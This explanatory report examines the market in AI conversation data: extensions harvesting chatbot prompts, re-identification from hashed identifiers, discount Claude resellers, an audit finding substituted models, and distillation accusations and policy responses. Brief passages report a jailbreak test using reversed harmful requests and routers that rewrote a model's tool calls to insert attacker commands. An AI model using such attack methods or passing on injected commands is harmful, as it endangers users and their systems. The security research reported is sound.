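Lee Dryburgh, a consultant who advises health brands on how they appear in AI answers, gained access to a commercial marketing platform and looked at what customers of this trade can see. Dryburgh gave the findings to the technology news site The Register. According to SC Media's *Expert flags misuse of AI chatbot messages*, 205 searches returned about 490 different prompts from at least 435 users, in 20 sensitive categories including mental health, medical diagnoses, financial hardship and immigration status.

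The platform stored the conversations word for word and identified each user by a hash, a string of characters computed from some original identifier. Briefly's *Chatbot data harvesting yields sensitive personal info* quotes Dryburgh's account of prompts containing real names, dates of birth, medical record numbers and diagnosis codes. One user included their first name and date of birth when asking a chatbot whether they were pregnant, according to The Daily Perspective's *Your AI Confessions Are Being Sold. Here's How* (2026), an AI-written digest of The Register's report.

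Dryburgh was most alarmed to find that healthcare workers had pasted patients' details into chatbots. The patients had not accepted an extension's privacy policy, even if all the workers had read and accepted one.

Dryburgh searched for sensitive prompts, so the 490 examples show that such prompts are in the database and easy to find, but not how common they are. They also don't show that Urban VPN was the source; Dryburgh attributes the data to browser extensions in general.

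### Why a hashed identifier does not make a chat anonymous

The platform used SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a fixed-length string. The same input always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from the string. But someone who can guess the input can check the guess. If a company hashes email addresses, anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for matches. The published accounts do not specify what the platform hashed.

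A hash also links a person's records to each other. If the same hash labels forty conversations and the user pastes a CV into one of them, anyone who reads that conversation can tell who wrote the other thirty-nine.

A copied conversation can identify someone even without a full name. Suppose a user gives a first name and a date of birth, in a country of 60 million people whose births are spread evenly over 80 years. About 2,050 people share each date of birth. If one person in 200 has that first name, around ten candidates remain. If another chat mentions the user's town, where 1% of the population lives, the expected number of other people who fit all three details falls to about 0.1. Someone with a suitable list of residents could therefore probably name the user. Data brokers are well placed to do this because they already hold other records to compare.

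Even without names and dates, what people discuss narrows down who they are. Schneier's *What LLMs Know About Their Users* reproduces a profile that a language model wrote of one user. It mentions work on the database SQLite and the web framework Django, plans for subscription billing through Stripe, and worries about the cost of storage at three named hosting companies. Probably very few programmers match all of these details, though thousands match each one. A person would need hours to compile such a profile from a long chat history, while a model can do it in moments and repeat it for every user in a database.

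People are also bad at noticing what they give away. Kanary's *We Doxxed Our Own Teammate Using ChatGPT*, a privacy company's blog post, describes a 2026 experiment in which 240 people tried to spot where their own writing revealed private details. They did only slightly better than chance. Their rewrites fixed the problem about 28% of the time, less often than ChatGPT's did. Most people paraphrased, which was the least effective approach, while being vaguer worked better. This suggests that redaction has to remove information as well as change the wording. The 28% figure measures how well people protect themselves, not how often a model could name the author of a chat.

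Some chat services disclose users' identities and conversations directly to outside tracking companies, without any browser extension. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined the websites of 42 chat services, including specialised health and legal services. On 21 of them, trackers received the titles of conversations, and on nine they received users' prompts word for word. Many of the sites also sent trackers the user's email address.

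### Who buys the conversations

The buyers in the published evidence are marketers. BiScience sells advertising intelligence, and Urban VPN said it disclosed prompts for marketing analytics. Dryburgh searched a platform for "generative engine optimisation", which helps companies get chatbots to mention their products. The platform's customers want to know what people ask, in those people's own words, which would explain why it kept the full text.

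Profound, a company in the same business, has been accused of gathering chats through browser extensions and reselling them. Briefly's *Your AI conversations are a new treasure trove for marketers* reports that Profound called the claim absurd and said that all its data was "100 percent opt-in". Profound licenses the data from established providers and compares the arrangement to Nielsen's audience panels, but members of a Nielsen panel know that they are on one. Urban VPN could also have said that its new users opted in, since they clicked through a prompt, so the phrase is weak evidence of what people understood.

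Neither Koi's report nor the coverage of Dryburgh's report describes a sale of conversations for model training. Urban VPN's records would be technically suitable for training, since they included both sides of each conversation and the model's name. But a developer who wanted many answers from a rival's model could get them more directly by sending it prompts.

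## Discount resellers of model access and the logs they keep

Anthropic does not sell Claude in mainland China, but many developers there use it. They buy access from resellers, known as transfer stations, for a fraction of Anthropic's price. Some developers say that resellers keep the logs and sell them to companies that train models. The evidence for this has improved during 2026 but is still limited.

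The best description of the business is Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk in May 2026. Resellers usually charged 70 to 90% less than Anthropic's list price. A typical rate was 1 yuan, or about 14 US cents, for usage that Anthropic would bill at $1.

### How the business works

To use a transfer station, a customer changes one setting in a coding tool so that requests go to the reseller's server outside China. The server forwards each request to Anthropic through one of the reseller's accounts and passes back the answer. Anthropic sees only the reseller's account, and the customer sees only the model name the reseller chooses to display. OpenRouter offers a similar service, but openly and at standard rates.

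The customers include individual programmers, companies that route internal work through a reseller, and developers who build the access into their own apps. People who use those apps may not know that a reseller is handling their words.

The trade in discounted model access is large. The security firm Team Cymru found more than 80,000 relay servers (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*). An occupant of one Beijing office building told The Information that about six of its 30 tenants sell access to American models (*How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*). Resellers were still advertising openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram in late November (Feldman, 2026, *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*).

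Chinese developers call the business "one fish, three meals" because a reseller can make money from the same request in three ways. It can charge more for access than it paid, cheat the customer, and sell the log. A reseller might cheat by charging for Opus, one of Anthropic's most expensive models, while sending the request to a cheaper Claude model or to a Chinese one such as GLM or Qwen.

Resellers may also bill for more tokens than the work needed, though not always on purpose. Providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, and a reseller that keeps moving a customer between accounts loses this discount. The customer then pays full price for the same context repeatedly.

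### What a log would have to be worth

Qian argues that resellers can offer cheap access through markups and substitution, but that they need income from logs to charge 10% or even 5% of the official price. Whether they need that income depends on what they pay for access.

Take an amount of usage that costs $1 at Anthropic's list price. If the reseller pays c for it and charges the customer p, then the income v that it needs from the log to break even is

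v = c − p

If the reseller charges $0.14 and pays $0.30 for each dollar of usage, it has to earn 16 cents per dollar from the log to break even. For a coding session that uses $5 worth of Claude, that comes to 80 cents.

If the reseller sends a share s of the usage to a substitute model that costs it m, its average cost becomes (1 − s)c + sm. The table uses invented costs and ignores the reseller's other expenses.

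| What the reseller does | Average cost | Price | Needed from the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the full list price | $1.00 | $0.14 | $0.86 |
| Pays 30 cents on the dollar | $0.30 | $0.14 | $0.16 |
| Pays 10 cents on the dollar | $0.10 | $0.14 | Nothing; it already makes 4 cents |
| Pays 30 cents, but sends half the usage to a 3-cent model | $0.165 | $0.14 | $0.025 |
| Pays 30 cents, but sends 60% of the usage to a 3-cent model | $0.138 | $0.14 | Nothing |

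A very low price is therefore poor evidence that a reseller sells logs. A reseller that buys credit cheaply enough can profit at almost any price, even if it deletes all its logs.

Some prices are lower than the ones Qian reported. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) ranks 49 resellers by discount, and the top ten charge between 94.1% and 97.8% less than the official price. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan. Lenhard describes this as 13 cents of usage per dollar spent, which would make the reseller more expensive than Anthropic. The figure should be about 0.13 yuan per dollar of usage, or just under 2 US cents. At that price, either the reseller gets the credit for almost nothing, the customer isn't getting what was advertised, or the reseller has another source of income.

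The resellers' prices for access also limit how much they can charge for a log. A laboratory that only wants Claude's answers can buy access at 14 cents on the dollar and ask its own questions. It has little reason to pay 86 cents for answers to someone else's questions unless it values what the customer contributed to the log, such as the real task, the private code and the corrections. But a reseller can sell the same log more than once, so four buyers paying 4 cents each would cover the 16-cent loss in the second row.

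Substituting other models for Claude also makes a reseller's logs less valuable to buyers who want Claude's answers. In the last row of the table, Claude handles only 40% of the usage, so most of the logs would contain other models' answers. The reseller would have to charge less for these logs unless it dishonestly left them all labeled as Claude's.

### Whether anyone sells the logs

Qian reports that several Chinese developers say resellers use cheap access to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs. However, Qian calls it "unverified" whether resellers systematically harvest and sell logs, and to whom. Qian later writes that users' data "demonstrably enters downstream markets", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* went further and presented the harvesting of user data as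 fact in its headline.

Qian found several datasets on Hugging Face that contain Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning and have no clear source. They might have come from a reseller, but someone with an ordinary Claude account could also have made them.

Lenhard, a software engineer who had dealt with this kind of abuse at an AI gateway, published further evidence on 28 June. Lenhard quotes a user of the Chinese forum V2EX, who wrote that companies with strong programming capabilities "are all distilling Claude" and that many distillers had made millions. The user would not name the companies. All the quoted posts come from this one anonymous account, and Willison (2026) identifies a single forum thread as the investigation's principal source.

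The posts also don't make clear whether other customers' logs are for sale or only access to the model. A company can distil Claude by buying cheap access and sending its own prompts, without seeing any other customer's logs. Anthropic likewise alleges that three laboratories generated 16 million exchanges with Claude themselves.

The evidence from network traffic is inconclusive. Team Cymru watched 17 relays that connected directly to Anthropic. They sent about 58 times as much data as they received, roughly 81 GB against 1.4 GB. Team Cymru considered this consistent with large-scale automated querying, but Markovic notes that the firm could not read the prompts or answers. Ordinary coding work would also produce lopsided traffic, because an agent typically resends the conversation so far, including the files it has read, with every new request.

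There is better evidence that some operators search the traffic for valuable data. Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes a study of 428 API routers, a category broader than Chinese resellers. The researchers sent a working Amazon cloud credential through the routers as bait, and 17 free routers used it. This means a person or program was reading the conversations, though it doesn't show that anyone sold them to an AI lab.

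The most specific allegation comes from a report that Anthropic published on 10 September, which 안 (2026) summarises in *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓*, a column for ZDNet Korea. According to the column, Anthropic alleges that a data vendor stored the conversations of users who reached Claude through a relay service, and that the Chinese AI company SenseTime bought these records from the vendor and used them for distillation.

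If this is true, at least one reseller's logs have reached a named buyer, which Qian could not establish in May. The column treats Anthropic's accusation as proof, but Anthropic competes with SenseTime and wants to shut the resellers down, though it is also well placed to investigate. One purchase would not show that most resellers sell logs, or that log sales explain their prices.

Anthropic also alleges that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, ran a proxy service through a separate company that hid the connection. A lab with its own reseller could collect logs without buying them. 안 discloses a business relationship with MiniMax.

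### An audit of 24 endpoints

Checking whether resellers supply the right model is easier than checking whether they sell logs. Researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security checked the models between September and December 2025. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls the resellers "shadow APIs".

The researchers began with 2,113 papers from two 2024 AI conferences, all with publicly released code. Of the 92 projects that called a language model's API, 21 used at least one reseller. The researchers then searched GitHub for the resellers' web addresses, which led to more projects and resellers, and repeated the search until they found nothing new. They identified 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals who did not clearly disclose their identities ran 15 of the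 17 services, and four services have since closed.

The researchers picked three popular services for closer study and labelled them A, E and H. They tested eight models on each, giving 24 endpoints, each of which is one model as sold by one service. The table lists the model each endpoint most resembled in a fingerprint test.

| Sold as | Reseller A | Reseller E | Reseller H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Match | Qwen2.5-7B |
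| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Match |
| GPT-5-mini | Match, but distant | Match | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Match |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Match, but distant | Match | Match |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | Match | Match | Match |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Match, but distant | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Match | DeepSeek-Chat |

Eleven endpoints, or 45.83%, resembled the wrong model. Another three, or 12.5%, resembled the right one but deviated substantially from the official version.

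Some of the 11 failures are stronger evidence of cheating than others. In four, the closest match was another developer's model. For example, a model sold as GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The other seven matched a different model from the same developer, and in two of those the match was bigger than the model advertised. A dishonest reseller has no obvious reason to supply GPT-5 to someone who ordered GPT-5-mini, so test errors or careless routing seem more likely in those two cases.

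Across the 24 endpoints, price did not predict how much accuracy a customer lost. Reseller A charged the full official price for the model it sold as GPT-5, which looked like GLM-4-9B. Reseller H charged 9% more than OpenAI for the model it sold as GPT-4o-mini, which looked like Qwen2.5-7B. The audit included no Claude models, so it doesn't show how often discount Claude sellers cheat.

Customers could easily miss a substitution. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B directly, it scored 42.93% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, close to the real GPT-4o-mini's 44.61%. The difference was larger on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, where they scored 3.33% and 14.44%.

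The audit's most quoted result is that Gemini-2.5-flash's accuracy on MedQA, a test based on American medical licensing questions, fell from 83.82% through Google's own API to about 37% through all three resellers. This drop is probably not evidence of model swapping, although Qian and 안 both cite it as such. All three resellers' endpoints matched Gemini-2.5-flash in the fingerprint test, though A's match was distant. The researchers suspect that the resellers supplied the real model but turned off or reduced its reasoning to save money.

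The three resellers' answers also agreed with Google's at almost the same rate, between 49.57% and 49.65%. The resellers may all have bought from the same supplier, which would fit Qian's account of a supply chain in which few businesses run more than one or two stages. The researchers say their data cannot establish the cause.

### How the fingerprint test works

Fingerprinting means inferring from its outputs which model is answering. The researchers used a program called LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of carefully chosen questions to the endpoint. It represents the answers as a list of numbers and compares this with stored lists for known models. The comparison uses Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance extended to many dimensions. For an endpoint with numbers a₁, a₂, … and a known model with numbers b₁, b₂, …, it is

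D = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …]

LLMmap picks the known model whose stored fingerprint is closest. The researchers counted a correct match as distant if its distance was more than 1.25 times that of the official API. DeepSeek-Chat had a distance of 11.83 through the official API, so the limit was 14.79. Reseller E's version still matched DeepSeek-Chat, but its distance was 21.28.

To measure LLMmap's error rates, the team set up six test endpoints, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the advertised model in 3% of trials and missed the substitute in 5%. At a 3% error rate, the resellers' 24 endpoints would have produced fewer than one false alarm on average if all had served the advertised model, but 11 failed. False alarms are therefore unlikely to explain the overall result, provided that the error rates from this small trial apply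 to real resellers.

A match still doesn't prove which model is running. LLMmap always returns the nearest entry on its list, even when the real model isn't listed and no entry is very close. The endpoint that H sold as DeepSeek-Chat was nearest to Google's Gemma-2-9B, but at a distance of 23.40, further than any official model was from its own fingerprint. This is fairly good evidence that the model wasn't DeepSeek-Chat, but weaker evidence that it was Gemma. A model trained to imitate another closely enough could also be identified as the original, and a reseller could switch models after the test.

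The researchers ran a second test, Model Equality Testing, which checks whether two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same source. It detected a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons between resellers and official APIs, but missed 18.67% of substitutions in the controlled trial. It also detected no significant difference between Reseller A's Gemini-2.5-pro answers and Google's on AIME, even though Reseller A's scored 40 percentage points lower. AIME has only 30 problems, which may be too few for the test to work well.

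### What a buyer of logs receives

A log labelled "GPT-5" may contain answers from GLM-4-9B. Someone who trains on it expecting to distil GPT-5 will instead copy a much weaker model. The reseller knows where it sent each request, but a later buyer has only the label. The buyer can't run LLMmap on old logs, because the program has to send its own prompts to the model. Tests for finished datasets have to work with whatever prompts the users happened to send.

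Even the right model may behave differently through a reseller. Zhang and colleagues tried to trick Gemini-2.5-flash into answering harmful requests by writing them backwards. On a scale where higher means more harmful, responses from Google's API scored 0.90 and those from resellers about 0.67. A buyer who tested the model through these resellers would therefore underestimate how harmful its responses to such requests can be.

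Logs can also be wrong about individual actions. Nine of the 428 routers in the study that Crosley describes rewrote the model's tool calls, inserting a command or software package of the attacker's choice. A log of that session could attribute the attacker's command to the model, and a student model trained on the log would learn to issue similar commands.

Mislabelling can also happen in the opposite direction. Anthropic claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly sent customers' prompts to Claude and passed off the answers as their own, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). If so, some logs labelled with a Chinese model's name contain Claude's answers, and their buyers have been unknowingly distilling Claude.

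None of this means that 45.83% of resellers' logs carry the wrong name. That figure gives each of the 24 endpoints equal weight, whereas a collection of logs contains more from the busy ones. If endpoint i supplies a share wᵢ of the logs and substitutes another model in a fraction fᵢ of them, the mislabelled share is

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₄f₂₄

If the 11 failing endpoints substitute every answer and the rest substitute none, the share of logs that are mislabelled equals the share of traffic the failing endpoints handle, whether that is 10% or 80%. If they handle 80% of the traffic but substitute only one answer in four, 20% of the logs are mislabelled. The audit did not measure traffic or how often each endpoint switched models, and it covered three services chosen partly for their popularity with researchers. A prospective buyer of resold Claude logs would need to know the mix of models in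 that batch, and the reseller is the person best able to tell them.

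## Anthropic's accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of sending their own questions to Claude through resellers to train their models on the answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Share | What Anthropic says it wanted |
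|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.9% | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 20.5% | Agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 78.5% | Agents' coding and tool use |

DeepSeek is the most famous of the three in the United States and came first in Anthropic's post, but its share was tiny.

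### The evidence and the replies

Anthropic says it identified each laboratory with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, other companies' observations. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests, and Anthropic used the metadata to trace them to particular researchers. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its public product roadmap, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

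Outsiders cannot check these claims because Anthropic described the evidence without publishing the requests or account records. The switch to the new model is weaker evidence than the prompts, because ordinary programmers also change models on release day and Anthropic reports that one reseller mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic describes variations of a single prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, and ordinary customers have little reason to send requests in that pattern.

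None of the three labs had replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and none seems to have answered the February accusation since.

Moonshot faced another accusation in July, when Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, claimed that it had distilled Anthropic's newer Fable model to build Kimi K3. Kratsios did not explain how the government knew, as Johnson reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). This time a Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, responded. According to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Xia pointed out that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have set a Guinness record.

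Two weeks is far too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, though it might be enough for a final round of fine-tuning. Researchers who defended Moonshot stressed the lack of evidence, as Shen reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026). Anthropic later wrote that most of the customer requests Moonshot relayed went to Opus models, and did not mention Fable in that account.

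### What a laboratory gains by asking the questions

The simplest way to use such exchanges is supervised fine-tuning on Claude's answers. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, which a student model can learn to imitate along with the final answer. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A lab can use such grades as rewards, so its model learns from Claude's judgment without copying Claude's prose. It can also have Claude write new tasks and train its own model on them with reinforcement learning.

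A laboratory that writes its own prompts doesn't have to search users' logs for the examples it needs. Suppose its model is bad at moving data between databases, and one coding session in 500 involves that task. The laboratory would have to buy logs of about 5 million sessions to find 10,000 examples, but it could get the same number by sending 10,000 requests of its own. It could also ask each question several times and keep only the answers that pass a test.

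Useful collections can be small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

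These exchanges don't involve ordinary users, who might report that an invoice is a cent too high or tell the agent to leave a test alone. The student model learns only from what the laboratory thought to ask, and no user corrects Claude when it misunderstands a request. Without users, the exchanges also contain little private information that could leak.

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic later alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi had fed their own users' conversations into Claude and trained on its responses. Xiaomi allegedly sent more than 400,000 requests, many from sessions that developers had run through third-party routing services. The requests contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users. If this is true, two companies ended up with copies of the users' questions and Claude's answers, including one company that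 the users had never chosen to deal with.

### How much distillation helps

Anthropic argues that distillation gives competitors powerful capabilities for a fraction of the usual time and cost, and that Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Nathan Lambert, who helped develop the open model Olmo 3, is more sceptical in his Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect, but thinks Moonshot and MiniMax collected enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of training.

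Lambert estimates the amount of training text by assuming that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens:

training tokens = number of exchanges × tokens per exchange

At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the 16.4 million exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax come to 164 to 410 billion tokens, which Lambert rounds to 150 to 400 billion. By comparison, Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data came to 20 billion tokens, and Lambert considers ten times that amount very reasonable.

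The estimate depends heavily on the assumed length of each exchange, because Anthropic did not publish the actual lengths. Much of a long coding exchange may be repeated context, which does not count as training text. If each exchange contained only 1,000 tokens of new response, the total would be about 16 billion tokens, slightly less than Olmo 3's data. The laboratories presumably also discarded some answers.

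Even a large collection may not help much. Lambert notes that training on a particular teacher's outputs sometimes makes the student worse, and that working out how to use them is a research problem. Reinforcement learning also limits the benefit, because the student has to learn from its own attempts rather than another model's, and generating them takes most of the computing power. However, a laboratory that is short of chips can use someone else's computing power through an API, which is much easier than smuggling in processors. Lambert concludes that Anthropic is right to be concerned but that distillation is not a crucial factor in the Chinese models' abilities.

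Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) credits much of the Chinese progress to new model designs, such as DeepSeek's more efficient methods of handling long texts, which a laboratory cannot simply obtain through distillation. This is a good argument against the view that the Chinese models are mere copies, but it doesn't show how well they would perform without the American models' answers.

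Anthropic's newer numbers are much larger than the ones Lambert analysed. In its September report, Anthropic attributes over 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times the February figure. It attributes 23 million to Moonshot and 151 million to Alibaba between May and July. On Lambert's assumptions, Alibaba's exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, made over 3 million exchanges in ten days, but used most of them to clean up material it had already collected rather than to get answers to copy. Anthropic says its own experiments found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these laboratories gathered, but it gives no figures.

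A joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), goes further and calls distillation the core of these companies' AI development. The agencies infer this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication, which are good evidence that the companies wanted the data but not of how much it improved their models. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in early 2025, months before either GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, so those two models could have contributed only to later versions.

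People with inside knowledge disagree too. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap between Chinese and American models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes the delay of Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly to better safeguards against distillation. This suggests that at least one laboratory had come to rely on American models' outputs, but it is only one person's account, and Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime.

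### Contract, copyright and hypocrisy

The companies' clearest legal argument is breach of contract. OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms require permission to do so. But the companies have rarely enforced these clauses. Lambert recalls that academics and open-model developers used to worry about them, and that nobody took action against the smaller groups. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two well-known research models, were trained on GPT models' outputs. Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit against the three laboratories when Lichtenberg wrote *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (2026).

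A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who opens an account under a false name has accepted Anthropic's terms, but a laboratory that buys old logs from a reseller may never have.

Copyright is less promising for the companies. American copyright law protects works by human authors, so it may not protect an answer that Claude wrote alone. The Fudan scholars find no clear precedent on whether distilling a competitor's data infringes its intellectual property. Trade-secret law also fits poorly because Anthropic shows the answers to paying customers, although the company might have a better case over reasoning that it deliberately hides.

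Many people found it hard to sympathise with Anthropic, which had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. Lichtenberg quotes one Reddit user who wrote, "How the turn tables." American laboratories built their models largely from other people's writing, mostly without asking or paying, so it is awkward for them to argue that learning from someone's text without permission is theft. Their own conduct does not excuse fake accounts or stolen payment cards, and Anthropic can consistently object to those while defending its own training as fair use.

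The Fudan scholars see the campaign as protection for American industry. They argue that training a leading model costs billions of dollars and that a rival that gets similar abilities cheaply lowers the return on that investment, so the companies want the government to step in. The government, in turn, can present Chinese progress as borrowed from American companies. Anthropic's February post lends this view some support, because in it the company uses the accusation to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already favoured, though this doesn't show that the accusation is false.

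The scholars' charge of double standards fits some of their examples better than others. Alpaca and Vicuna are fair comparisons in that they were also trained on another model's outputs. Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but that is not a fair comparison because Moonshot had released the model openly.

### What the US government has done

On 23 April 2026, Kratsios signed a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation, as PBS reported in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). The memo committed the administration to sharing information with American developers, helping them coordinate and develop best practices, and exploring ways to hold foreign companies accountable. In it, Kratsios accepted that distillation also has legitimate uses.

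The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would give the government 180 days to identify foreign companies that had extracted capabilities from American models, and the account networks that had helped them. The government would publish a list of the attackers and decide whether to restrict exports to them. The president could choose whether to freeze their American assets, which would leave room for bargaining. The investigation might help settle the argument over how much distillation matters, because it would examine individual companies rather than rely only on their competitors' disclosures.

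Critics disliked the bill's reliance on breaches of companies' terms of service, though they did not object to punishing fraud. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports the concern that such terms are an unreliable basis for federal sanctions because they vary between companies and can change often. The suggested alternative is to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and to publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation.

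| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| White House memo, April | Executive policy | Commits the administration to help developers, but does not ban distillation |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Proposed | Would create a public list of attackers and allow sanctions |
| NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, September | Voluntary | Recommends detection, altered responses and information sharing |
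| Bill on federal guidance, October | Proposed | Would have the government develop guidance on distillation attacks |
| Commerce Department chip rule, 19 November | In force | Requires licences for large-scale overseas computing; does not regulate distillation |

The October bill has sponsors from both parties (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Supporters of the April bill hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. The House had passed its version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*), but on 15 November Hansen was still urging the government to pass the distillation measure (2026, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*). By early December there was no sign that the measure had become law, and distillation itself remains legal.

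Companies voluntarily share information about attacks through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but they are unsure how much competition law allows them to share. Diplomacy has achieved little so far. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. After the September advisory, China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the US acted on them, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

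In the advisory, the agencies recommend that developers "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, to make the answers less useful for training. Resellers mix laboratories' requests with those of ordinary programmers, so a developer that followed this advice could give some of those programmers worse answers too. Anyone who later bought the programmers' logs could not easily tell which answers the developer had altered.

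## Developers who publish or sell their coding sessions

Some users were deliberately sharing their logs even before coding agents became common. ShareGPT collected ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to post, and in 2023 researchers trained the open chatbot Vicuna on them. These users were evidently willing to publish their chats without being paid, but they had agreed to let other people read them, not to have models trained on them. WildChat offered free use of ChatGPT to people who first consented to having their conversations collected, and this was enough to bring in more than a million conversations.

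### Three ways to give a session away

Coding agents make sessions easier to publish or sell by saving them in full on the user's machine. According to *The Coding Agent Data Deal*, Claude Code's settings in January 2026 gave users only two options, sharing sessions with Anthropic or opting out. Anyone who wanted the data to go elsewhere had to arrange it themselves.

DataClaw is a free program that turns a user's history with Claude Code, Codex and other agents into a dataset and publishes it on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Its developer calls it "a performance art project" and complains that Anthropic built its models on freely shared information and then tried to stop others from doing the same, "pulling up the ladder behind them". peteromallet's *DataClaw* page on GitHub links this complaint to Anthropic's February post about distillation attacks. The exports suit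 the protest because they contain Claude's answers and, unless the user opts out, its reasoning. The project had 2,046 GitHub stars by June, but stars are much like bookmarks and don't show that anyone published a session.

Hugging Face began supporting agent traces on 7 April 2026, as it announced in *Agent Traces on the Hub* (2026). Users upload the raw files that Claude Code, Codex or Pi saves, and the site displays each session in a viewer. Users can keep the files private.

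Trace Commons, a non-profit, is building a single shared collection of donated coding sessions for training. *An open commons for code agent traces*, by Trace Commons, limits donations to work on public, openly licensed code and excludes anything private, proprietary or belonging to a client. The project was receiving sessions by June, including one about deploying Trace Commons itself.

| | DataClaw | Direct upload to Hugging Face | Trace Commons |
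|---|---|---|---|
| Code allowed | Any project the user does not exclude | Any | Public and openly licensed only |
| Redaction | Program removes file paths, usernames, email addresses, recognisable secrets and anything the user lists | Left to the uploader | Program removes file paths, usernames and secrets on the donor's machine |
| Licence | Describes the dataset as "yours to share" | Uploader's choice | CC-BY-4.0 |
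| Consent | User chooses agents and projects, exports a local copy, attests to checking it, then approves publication | The upload itself | Donor sees what the program removed, then confirms |
| Review by someone else | None | None | A maintainer, before publication |

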